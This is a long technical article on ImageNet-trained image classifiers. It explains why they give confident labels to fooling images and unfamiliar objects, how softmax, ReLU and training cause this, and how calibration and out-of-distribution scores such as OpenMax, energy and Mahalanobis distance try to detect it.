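Starting from a pretrained network saves less time than it seems to once the pretraining is counted. Kaiming He and colleagues assume 100 passes through ImageNet-1k for the pretraining, which is about 128 million images counting repeats, plus about 3 million for 24 passes through COCO. Training from scratch on COCO takes about 8.5 million, although COCO images are larger and contain more objects. But someone who downloads a trained network from PyTorch doesn't have to repeat the pretraining.

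### Its role in 2026

ImageNet-1k stopped being the largest thing one could train on long ago. The contest winners themselves had gone beyond it. Two of AlexNet's seven networks trained first on all of ImageNet, 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and a single network trained this way had an error 1.6 points lower than the ordinary version. (It also had an extra layer, so the data may not deserve all of the credit.)

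In *On The State of Data In Computer Vision*, Emam, Kondrich and colleagues (2021) found that new public labelled datasets had stayed at roughly the size of ImageNet since 2012. They worked for Scale AI, which sells labelling and so stood to benefit from their conclusion that human labels remain indispensable. Most of the growth in image datasets came from images that nobody had labelled for training.

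In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues trained networks on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photographs, using their hashtags as labels. Their best network trained on 940 million photographs with about 1,500 hashtags and, after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, reached a top-1 accuracy of 85.4%. The team had picked those hashtags because they matched ImageNet-1k classes, so the contest's list of labels shaped a training set hundreds of times larger than the contest's own.

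Later methods trained without labels. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) learned from 142 million photographs, and a linear probe on its frozen features reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1k. The team still used ImageNet to build the pretraining set, gathering many of the photographs by searching the web for images similar to those in ImageNet and other curated datasets. Another line of work, which began with CLIP in 2021, learns from captioned photographs and can use words as labels.

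For models like these, researchers use ImageNet-1k at the end, either as the last set for fine-tuning or to fit a linear probe that compares one set of features with another. It also remains the common benchmark. In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues wrote in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that top-1 accuracy on its validation images is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, and that ImageNet-1k results appear in virtually every recent paper on a new vision architecture. They are relabelling those images, so they have some interest in the set being seen as important, but few people in the field would dispute the point.

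### One list replaces another

Transfer learning usually replaces ImageNet's thousand labels with another fixed list. Suppose a botanist replaces a network's output layer with one trained on five kinds of flower. The network will then label the photograph of the Samoyed as one of those flowers, even though it may still contain the features that once identified the breed.

A longer list of labels does not help much by itself. Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained a network on 10,184 ImageNet categories. Its top-1 error was 67.4%, compared with 37.5% for the thousand classes of the 2010 contest, and it would still have given one of its 10,184 labels to a photograph of anything outside those categories.

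Pretraining on a larger image collection can improve a classifier's features, which may make unfamiliar images easier to detect, but it does not add any labels to the output layer.

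## Why unfamiliar images get confident labels, 2014–2026

The software package Caffe came with a trained copy of AlexNet, so by 2014 researchers could try the network on any picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used this copy to search for pictures that it labeled confidently, whether or not the pictures showed anything.

They bred the pictures with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help:

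1. For each of the thousand classes, store the picture that has so far received the highest probability for that class.
2. Pick a stored picture at random and change it at random.
3. Run the new picture through AlexNet. If it beats the stored picture for any class, it takes that picture's place.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations.

The team tried two ways of representing a picture. In the first, a picture is a list of pixel values that starts as random noise, and the algorithm changes each value independently. In the second, a picture is a formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position. The formula combines simple functions such as sine waves, so one change can affect the whole picture, and the pictures tend to have symmetry and repeated patterns.

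After 20,000 generations, the noise pictures had a median confidence of only 21.59% across the thousand classes, although for 45 classes the search found a picture with at least 99%. The formula pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as natural photographs, and many had at least 99.99%. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, because visitors to the website Picbreeder had used the same kind of formula to breed pictures that both people and AlexNet could name. Instead, they mostly got abstract patterns that a person would not connect with the label.

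The patterns contain fragments of the objects named in their labels. The "starfish" pairs orange with a watery blue, red stitches cross the white "baseball", and rows of buttons fill the "remote control". Many pictures repeat one fragment over and over, and when the team removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell slightly. The extra buttons raised its confidence in the "remote control" label even though no real remote control has that many. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned small and medium-sized details of objects rather than their overall structure.

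Different networks share some of these details. When the team trained two networks of the same design from different random starting weights, the two gave the same label to about 64% of the pictures evolved on either one, but both were at least 99% confident on only about 6%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, a more accurate network of a different design, the labels matched for 17% to 21% of the pictures, still far above the roughly 0.1% expected from random labels.

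Fooling images prove that a classifier can confidently label a meaningless image, but they don't show how often this would happen in practice, because a search had to run for thousands of generations to find them. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a simple confidence check, a threshold on the softmax probability, helps somewhat with unknown objects but doesn't solve the problem of fooling images.

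### People with the same choice of labels

A person forced to label an abstract golden blob might also choose "bagel". *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested this with 48 of the formula pictures. In the first experiment, people saw a picture with two labels, AlexNet's and one taken from another picture, and guessed which was the machine's. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a later version, people saw all 48 labels at once and answered the question "What is this?" instead of guessing the machine's label. 90% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than expected by chance.

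In the preprint of their paper, Zhou and Firestone (2018) compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud. They write that people distinguish between looking like a dog and looking to be a dog, but a network can only pick the best match from its list. On this view, the label "bagel" is less strange than it seems, because the picture looks more like a bagel than a baseball.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the 90% figure counted a person as agreeing with AlexNet if they matched it on as few as two of the 48 pictures. On average, people matched it on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on half or more. Much of the agreement came from a few pictures, such as one labelled "chain-link fence" that does look like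 a chain-link fence.

How often people agreed with AlexNet's labels also depended on the alternatives they were offered. AlexNet labelled a fluorescent orange curve "volcano", and Dujmović and colleagues offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which can show the same kind of curve. Across ten such pictures, people chose AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

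Forced choice therefore explains part of the label. If nothing on the list fits, both people and networks can fall back on colour and texture. It doesn't explain the confidence, since AlexNet gave these pictures over 99% with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" all on its list, while people couldn't decide between them. (Guessing a machine's answer is also a different thing from being fooled oneself, as *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) points out.)

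Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's answers might look just as confident if one treated them as votes and applied softmax. In an invented example, 20 people choose one label, 15 choose another, and each of the other 46 labels gets three votes. Softmax gives the winner 0.993 when applied to the vote counts, but only 0.02 when applied to the shares of the same vote, because the shares are much smaller numbers.

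### The list forces a label but not the confidence

A closed-set classifier has to return one of its thousand labels, but nothing in softmax prevents it from giving each of them 0.001. The confidence depends on how far the largest logit is above the others. If the other 999 logits are all zero and the largest is z, then

confidence = e^z / (e^z + 999)

| Largest logit | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
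| 3.45 | 0.03 |
| 6.9 | 0.5 |
| 10.35 | 0.97 |
| 13.8 | 0.999 |

Each of the 999 other classes adds 1 to the denominator. At z = 6.9, the exponential is about 992, roughly equal to their total. At z = 13.8, it is about 985,000, which is far larger. Doubling the logit therefore raises the classifier's confidence from about 50% to about 99.9%, although the label stays the same.

A longer list of labels makes high confidence harder to reach. If all other logits are zero, a logit of 6.9 gives a probability of 0.99 with ten classes but only 0.5 with a thousand. Similar classes also split the probability between them: if two breeds of spaniel both have a logit of 13.8, each gets just under 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this may be why the evolved pictures got their lowest confidences for dogs and cats. Their other explanation is that AlexNet had seen so many photographs of dogs and cats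 that it had overfitted less on them.

### How training widens the gaps

If the labelled class of a training photograph has a logit of 6.9 and every other class has a logit of zero, the cross-entropy loss is 0.70. The loss falls to 0.001 at a logit of 13.8 and to 0.000001 at 20.7. It never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little more by widening the gap between the labelled class and the others.

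A network can reduce its training loss without learning anything new about images. Once it labels a training photograph correctly, doubling all the weights and constants in its output layer doubles every logit and reduces the loss on that photograph. It also doubles the logits for every other image. If the largest logit for a photograph of an unlisted animal was 6.9, it becomes 13.8, and the network's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.999, even though the features have not changed. Many training procedures include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

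Training could in principle hold down the logits of unfamiliar images, but it never receives any. For each class c, the slope of the loss is

slope for logit z_c = (probability of c) − (target for c)

Training moves each logit against its slope. If a photograph of a sea lion has a probability of 0.6 for "sea lion", the slope is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, and training raises that logit. If a photograph of a violin has a probability of 0.01 for "sea lion", the slope is 0.01 − 0 = +0.01, and training lowers the logit. A photograph of an elephant seal would also need its "sea lion" logit lowered, but no training photograph is labeled "elephant seal".

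The features a network learns for "sea lion" only have to separate sea lions from the other 999 classes. Flippers, wet skin and a beach may be enough for that, and a picture of an elephant seal can show all three. The picture then activates the features learned from sea lions, and no other class on the list fits it better.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier as estimating p(y|x), the probability of a label y given a picture x, which divides the space of all possible pictures among its classes. The region assigned to "sea lion" can be vastly larger than the region that contains photographs of sea lions. A picture in it can be far from the border with any other class and also far from every photograph of a sea lion. A model that also estimated p(x), the probability of the picture itself, might give such a picture a low probability. In 2014 no such model worked on images as large as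 ImageNet's, and later ones gave high probabilities to pictures unlike their training data.

One result supports the idea that the missing examples matter. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with fooling images as a 1,001st class, and the median confidence of newly evolved pictures fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. (The same treatment failed for a classifier of handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds.)

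### The ReLU theorem

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a large family of networks must produce high-confidence predictions somewhere far from the training data. These networks, like AlexNet and the ResNets, use the function max(0, x), known as ReLU, between layers. The researchers multiply all the pixel values of a picture x by a number α and examine what happens as α grows.

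1. For a given picture, each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as this pattern of on and off stays the same, the logit for class k is v_k · x + a_k, a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.
2. The network has a finite number of ReLUs and therefore a finite number of patterns. These divide the space of inputs into regions with flat sides. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it can never come back.
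3. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. It can pass through only finitely many regions and can't return to any of them, so in the end it must stay in one for good.
4. In that last region, the logit for class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class, and its lead grows in proportion to α while the constants stay fixed.
5. The confidence is 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As every lead grows without limit, the sum shrinks to zero and the confidence approaches 1.

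The proof works only if a single class has the largest v_k · x. Hein and colleagues therefore assume that no two classes have identical weights in a region, and they state the result for "almost any" picture, which excludes exact ties. They find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks the assumption.

Correcting the finished logits doesn't avoid the theorem's result. If all the logits are divided by ten, for example, a larger α produces the same confidence as before. A radial basis function network can avoid the problem, because each of its logits is a sum of terms that shrink as the picture gets further from stored training examples. Hein and colleagues also prove that far from all of these examples, every logit is close to zero and every class gets nearly the same probability. Such a network also has a fixed list of labels with no "none of these" option, so the list alone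 can't produce the high confidence.

### How far the theorem reaches

α can't grow without limit in a real image, because a pixel can be no brighter than white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much of it still holds, they took images of random noise, scaled up the pixel values of each one until the network was 99.9% confident, and then clipped those values back into the permitted range.

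| Training set | Median α needed for 99.9% confidence | Share with over 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping hardly helped, so these networks give confident labels to meaningless pictures even within the permitted range. However, if the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 88% of the values are at the maximum after scaling by 8.1 and clipping. The result is a mostly white picture with coloured specks, which a camera would not normally produce.

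None of the four networks was trained on ImageNet-1k. The theorem holds for any number of classes, but it gives no figure for how much scaling a thousand-class network would need. It also doesn't cover Vision Transformers, which multiply parts of the input by each other and so do not reduce to weighted sums within regions.

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary unfamiliar pictures, which says more about everyday use. The network trained on CIFAR-10 had the following averages:

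| Pictures | Average confidence |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 |
| House numbers | 0.800 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 |
| ImageNet photographs, without classes similar to CIFAR-10's | 0.757 |

With ten classes, an even spread would give each class a probability of 0.1. The network was less confident about unfamiliar pictures than about its own test set, but still far more confident than it should have been.

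### When strangeness lowers confidence

For images within the normal range of brightness, confidence often falls as the images become less like the training data, although the theorem might suggest that it rises steadily. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly strange inputs, such as digits rotated further from upright. They measured strangeness by how easily a simple classifier could tell the test images from the training images. The networks' outputs came closer to a constant as the test images became stranger.

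The constant is the best output a network could give without using the image. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is each class's share of the training set. For ImageNet-1k, which has 732 to 1,300 training images per class, that share would be between about 0.0006 and 0.001 for every label, close to the even spread that Roady and colleagues called ideal for novel images.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the size of the features. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to patterns in the training images, and an unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so the products are smaller. This shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output. The team calculated what the last layers would produce from the biases alone, and the result was very close to the constant.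 They found the same shrinkage in a 50-layer ResNet trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on sketches and other renditions.

Kang and colleagues also analyze ReLU networks mathematically. Their result is compatible with that of Hein and colleagues because it assumes that inputs have a limited size, while the earlier proof lets them grow without limit. A strange image of ordinary brightness can produce small features, and the same image with its pixel values multiplied by a thousand can still produce enormous logits.

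The drift has exceptions, and they fit the account of confidence given above. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead a classifier, the features became larger than those of ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The search for fooling images probably works in a similar way, since it selects the pictures that best match the network's weights. In another network, which estimates people's ages from photographs, blurring the faces moved the predictions towards the average, but adding speckled noise made them higher. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the noise activated a feature the network had learned from ordinary faces.

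The main gap in this evidence is that no image test used photographs of classes missing from the list. The tests used known classes in unfamiliar forms, such as drawings of objects on the list. The results are also averages over whole test sets, so an average that moves towards the constant can still include many confident mistakes.

Even a complete drift would not let the classifier decline to answer. Kang and colleagues illustrated this with a game on CIFAR-10 that awards 1 point for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Always choosing the same class is right one time in ten, so it averages 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points. As the images get stranger, the predictions of a network trained to predict these scores drift towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often. An ordinary classifier never abstained, because abstaining was never the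 right answer in its training data.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In 2022, Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed a related idea, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that methods that use a network to spot new kinds of object succeed by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of anything new. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) uses the term "familiarity score" for a number that ranks images in this way, and gives the largest softmax probability as one example.

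If the hypothesis is right, an unfamiliar image should get a confident label when it shares many features with a known class. A picture of random static has few of the features the network learned, so its logits should be low. An elephant seal has most of the features of a sea lion, and the network may have no feature for its missing ear flaps, since it never needed one to tell the thousand classes apart. The hypothesis also predicts that a check on familiarity might reject a real sea lion that is mostly hidden behind a rock, because few familiar features are visible.

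This agrees with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured. It also helps explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel could rank images fairly well by confidence even though the confidence values were far too high.

### Calibration from 2017 to 2026

Researchers have separately studied whether confidence is accurate for familiar images. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group test images by confidence, find the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by the number of images in each group. If half the images are in a group with an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other half are in a group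 with 0.6 for both, the ECE is 0.05.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated, with confidence that was systematically too high. Depth, width, weight decay and batch normalization (a step that rescales the numbers inside a network during training) all affected calibration.

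Guo and colleagues recommended a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T chosen on images held back from training. In the arithmetic above, T = 2 reduces the logit from 13.8 to 6.9 and the confidence from 0.999 to 0.5. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. The usual explanation, that large networks can memorise their training photographs and then keep increasing their confidence in them, therefore can't fully explain overconfidence.

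*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reexamined calibration four years after Guo and colleagues studied it. According to the 2025 review, this later research found that a network's structure matters more than its size, and that recent networks are among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, such as Vision Transformers.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current networks, unlike the overconfident networks before them, tend to be underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they are right more often than their confidence suggests. The more accurate networks were worse calibrated. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer with an accuracy of 81.8% had an ECE of 0.038.

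Changes in training may be part of the reason. One popular technique, mixup, blends two training photographs and their labels in the same proportion, for example 0.7 of one class and 0.3 of another. The loss for that target is lowest when the two logits differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so training on the blended photographs doesn't keep pushing the gap wider. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) lists mixup among the methods known to improve calibration substantially.

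The same paper points out that standard calibration methods assume each image has a single correct label. For the photograph of a strawberry and an apple, a confident "apple" counts as an error, so calibration lowers the network's confidence. Some of the measured miscalibration may therefore come from the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* proposes adjusting the logits to match the spread of answers from several human annotators.

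Good calibration on ImageNet-1k doesn't carry over to images of classes outside its list. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on the validation images, so that 80% of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. If one in ten of the images it later labels with that confidence shows a class outside the list, only 72% of those labels are correct, because the network has no correct label for the unknown classes. Temperature scaling can't separate known from unknown classes, since it divides the logits for a sea lion, which is on the list, and an elephant seal, which isn't, by the same number.

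## Scores for spotting unfamiliar images, 2016–2026

A trained classifier turns a photograph into features, then logits, then probabilities. An OOD score can use any of these, but each step can lose information that would have shown the photograph to be unfamiliar. The scores below are all post-hoc detectors, so anyone with a copy of the trained network can add one.

### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that adds an "unknown" output. OpenMax relies on the pattern of all the logits. For a photograph of a hammerhead shark, AlexNet produces a high logit for "hammerhead", fairly high ones for other sharks, whales and large fish, and low ones for birds and baseballs. A fooling image evolved to be classified as "hammerhead" raises that one logit without reproducing the rest of the pattern.

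The preparation takes one pass through the training images. For each class:

1. Keep the training images that the network labels correctly, and average their lists of 1,000 logits. The average is the typical pattern for the class.
2. Measure how far each of these images is from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve that statisticians use for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. For an image at distance d from the average, the curve gives an estimated probability F(d) that the image is an outlier:

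F(d) = 1 − e^(−((d − τ)/λ)^κ)

Here τ, λ and κ are the fitted constants. A new image then goes through three steps:

1. Take the α classes with the highest logits, for example the top ten. Multiply the logit of the class in place i by 1 − ((α − i)/α) × F(d), so that an outlier loses most of its leading logit.
2. Add up everything removed in this way and use the total as the logit of a new class, "unknown".
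3. Apply softmax to all 1,001 logits. Reject the image if "unknown" comes first or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

(The published formula has the exponential alone in place of F. Taken literally, that would penalise the images closest to the average, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

Suppose an image has a logit of 10 for "hammerhead" and 0 for every other class. Softmax gives "hammerhead" a probability of 0.96. If F is 0.8, the multiplier for the top-ranked class is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. OpenMax therefore reduces the "hammerhead" logit to 2.8 and assigns the other 7.2 to "unknown", which then has the highest probability, 0.57. In two published examples, softmax gave fooling images probabilities of 1.0 and 0.98, and OpenMax gave both 0.00. The probabilities for real photographs of the same classes were almost unchanged.

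Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 80,000 images: the 50,000 validation images, 15,000 fooling images, and 15,000 photographs from classes that the ImageNet contest had dropped since 2010. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than AlexNet alone, and 3,450 more than AlexNet with the best confidence threshold. The threshold alone therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain. Some of the rest probably came from the fooling images, which OpenMax rejects very well but few users will encounter.

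OpenMax works least well on unknown classes that are similar to known ones. A different kind of shark can produce nearly the same pattern of logits as a hammerhead, so Bendale and Boult also kept the threshold on the largest probability. They suggest tuning the method's several settings with a sample of unknown images.

OpenMax also rejects many ordinary photographs that show several objects. One ImageNet photograph labeled "agama", a kind of lizard, also shows a jeep. OpenMax rejected "agama" for the whole picture, but when Bendale and Boult made separate crops of the lizard and the jeep, it accepted each under the right label.

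### What softmax discards

Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score, also called the maximum softmax probability, needs no preparation, and its only setting is the threshold. Its weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the score ignores their overall level. The table shows how this affects a check for unfamiliar images, using three images and a classifier with three classes. The last two columns give alternative scores that take the level into account.

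| Image | Logits | Confidence | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 8, 7 | 0.84 | 10 | 10.2 |
| B | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 3 | 3.2 |
| C | 10, 10, 7 | 0.49 | 10 | 10.7 |

A and B have the same gaps between their logits, so softmax gives them the same confidence, and no confidence threshold can accept one and reject the other. Yet A matches all three classes far better than B does. If B is an unfamiliar image that matches nothing well, its low logits could help identify it, but the confidence score doesn't reflect them because softmax uses only the gaps.

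C matches two classes equally well, as a clear photograph of a dog might if the list has two similar breeds. It has the lowest confidence of the three, so a confidence check would reject it first, even though its logits are as high as A's.

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues argue in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2022) that images like C make confidence a poor score for datasets with many classes, because low confidence may mean only that the exact class is hard to tell.

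### Maximum logit and energy

The simplest way to keep the level of the logits is to use the largest one as the score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on three networks trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes. They collected over 700,000 photographs of species that ImageNet does not contain to use as unknown images. The average AUROC was about 54% with confidence and about 62% with the maximum logit, which scored higher in 28 of the 30 pairings of a network with a group of species. The maximum logit is still a weak check, and neither score did better than chance for mammals.

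The maximum logit's advantage over confidence was much larger for networks that score each class separately as present or absent, as entrants in PASCAL VOC did. On PASCAL VOC photographs, with 20 unlisted ImageNet classes as unknowns, FPR@95 was 82.3% with confidence and 35.6% with the maximum logit. The comparison slightly favors the maximum logit, because the network wasn't trained for use with softmax. But it also shows that low values for every class can help identify an unknown image when the values don't have to add up to a fixed total.

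The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses all the logits:

energy score = ln(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_1000))

This is the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Energy in physics has the opposite sign, so papers often say that unfamiliar images have high energy. With the sign used here, higher scores indicate familiar images. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives a general version that divides the logits by a temperature T before the sum and multiplies the logarithm by T.

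*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) derives the relation between the three scores:

ln(confidence) = maximum logit − energy score

For image A this is 10 − 10.17 = −0.17, and e^(−0.17) is 0.84. A familiar image tends to raise both terms on the right, so the subtraction cancels much of the evidence that it is familiar. In a real example from the 2020 paper, the network gave a confidence of 1.0 to an ordinary test image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, which it had not learned to label. Their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

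The energy score is also appealing in theory. If one treats e^(energy score), divided by a constant, as the probability p(x) of an image, then ranking images by energy score ranks them by how likely they are. An ordinary classifier doesn't guarantee this, however. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the 2020 paper shows that training with cross-entropy helps to push the energy of training images in the right direction. But the loss depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all thousand logits for an image raises its energy score by 5 without changing the loss, so the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, which the score depends on.

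In practice, the level of the logits often helps to spot unfamiliar images because it is related to the length of the feature vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared features. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *Open-Set Recognition*, citing earlier work, that unknown images tend to have shorter feature vectors than known ones. This agrees with the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues measured. If a network has no constants in its last layer, halving the features halves the logits, so (10, 8, 7) becomes (5, 4, 3.5). The confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63 because the gaps between the logits have also halved, but the maximum logit also reflects the drop in level, falling from 10 to 5.

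Maximum logit and energy don't flag an elephant seal as unfamiliar when it strongly activates the features for "sea lion", because both scores are then high, along with the classifier's confidence.

### Mahalanobis distance

A logit grows as an image moves further in the direction of a class, even if it goes far beyond all the training images of that class. A distance in the features avoids this, because an image far from every class counts as unfamiliar whichever side of a border it is on. The best-known version comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). For an image with feature vector f, it is

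score = −min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training set, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much the features vary around these averages and which features vary together. The expression after "min" is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the score uses its smallest value across the classes.

Dividing by the covariance measures each difference in units of normal variation. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, and the class average is (0, 0). An image at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9/1 + 0/25 = 9, and one at (0, 5) has 0/1 + 25/25 = 1. The second image is further away in straight-line distance, but a difference of 5 is routine for the second feature, whereas 3 is unusual for the first.

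The original method shifts the pixels slightly towards the nearest class, computes the distance at every layer, and combines the distances using weights fitted to examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Later comparisons usually omit the pixel shift and the weighting, and compute the distance using only the features just before the logits.

The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, a bell curve in many dimensions, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Real features fit this assumption only roughly. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) write in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* that the score did well on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 but was unstable in early tests on ImageNet.

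*Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces much of the problem to the length of the feature vector. A short vector can be closer to a class average than a long one, even if it points in quite a different direction. Take a class with average (4, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 for both features:

| Image | Features | Squared distance | Features at length 1 | Squared distance at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
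| Known, long features | (8, 1) | 17 | (0.99, 0.12) | 0.02 |
| Unknown, short features | (1, 1) | 10 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.59 |

Before normalisation, the unknown image looks more familiar than the known one. Scaling both vectors and the class average to length 1 reverses the order. (The last column uses plain distance for simplicity.) *Mahalanobis++* divides every feature vector by its length, then computes the averages and covariance from the normalised vectors. The paper reports better detection across a range of networks, training methods and test sets, and shows that the normalised features are closer to the Gaussian clouds the formula assumes.

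The short feature vectors of unknown images help the maximum logit but harm the plain Mahalanobis score. Normalising the vectors makes the Mahalanobis distance more reliable by discarding their length, although for some networks that length helps identify unknown images.

### Better classifiers reject better

Another way to improve the detection of unfamiliar images is to keep the same score and use a better network. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in five small datasets and treated the remaining classes as unknown. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones had a correlation of 0.95. Part of this correlation probably comes from the datasets, because handwritten digits are easy to label and also easy to tell apart from other digits.

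The ImageNet test avoids that problem because all the networks learned the same thousand classes. As unfamiliar images, Vaze and colleagues used images from 1,000 classes in the full database that are far from ImageNet-1k in the WordNet hierarchy and 1,000 that are close to it. Across several families of networks, the correlation was 0.63 for the distant classes and 0.88 for the close ones. Among five ResNets, which differ mainly in depth, it was 1.00 and 0.99, respectively.

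A Vision Transformer did not fit the trend. However, it had first trained on the larger ImageNet database, which contains the classes it was supposed not to know, so its result is weak evidence for or against the trend.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the training with standard techniques, such as running it for longer and using more varied versions of each photograph. They compared the results with ARPL+CS, one of the best methods designed specifically to reject unknown classes.

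| AUROC for unknown classes | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, as earlier work reported it | 67.7% | 57.7% |
| Confidence, better training | 90.1% | 82.7% |
| Maximum logit, better training | 93.6% | 83.0% |
| ARPL+CS, as its designers reported it | 91.0% | 78.2% |
| ARPL+CS, better training | 93.9% | 82.5% |

On TinyImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, better training added 25 points, while changing the score added only 0.3. When the baseline was trained as carefully as the specialised method, the specialised method had almost no advantage. Many papers had compared a well-trained new method with a poorly trained baseline, so part of the progress they reported may have come from better training.

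Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. With unlimited data, a network trained with cross-entropy would be perfectly calibrated, so a more accurate network should be closer to that ideal, and its low confidence should be a better sign that an image is unfamiliar. This explanation is the weakest part of the paper, because calibration concerns images of known classes, and in later measurements on ImageNet the more accurate networks were worse calibrated.

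AUROC doesn't always rise with accuracy. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. Average AUROC rose with accuracy at first, then fell slightly for training recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as mixup. AUROC can also be low even when it correlates strongly with accuracy. With a 50-layer ResNet that labelled 78.8% of known images correctly, the maximum logit reached an AUROC of only 72.8% on the close classes.

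### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no adjustment can make these scores reliable. Scores computed from logits measure how uncertain the network is about which known label fits. Scores computed from features measure how far an image is from the training images in the features the network happened to learn. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different distribution than the training images. The scores often give the right answer anyway, but Li and colleagues designed experiments to find cases where they don't.

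In the simplest experiment, a small ResNet trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate cats from dogs, so its last-layer features for the two overlapped almost entirely, even though the dogs were easy to recognise as new from the pixels. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

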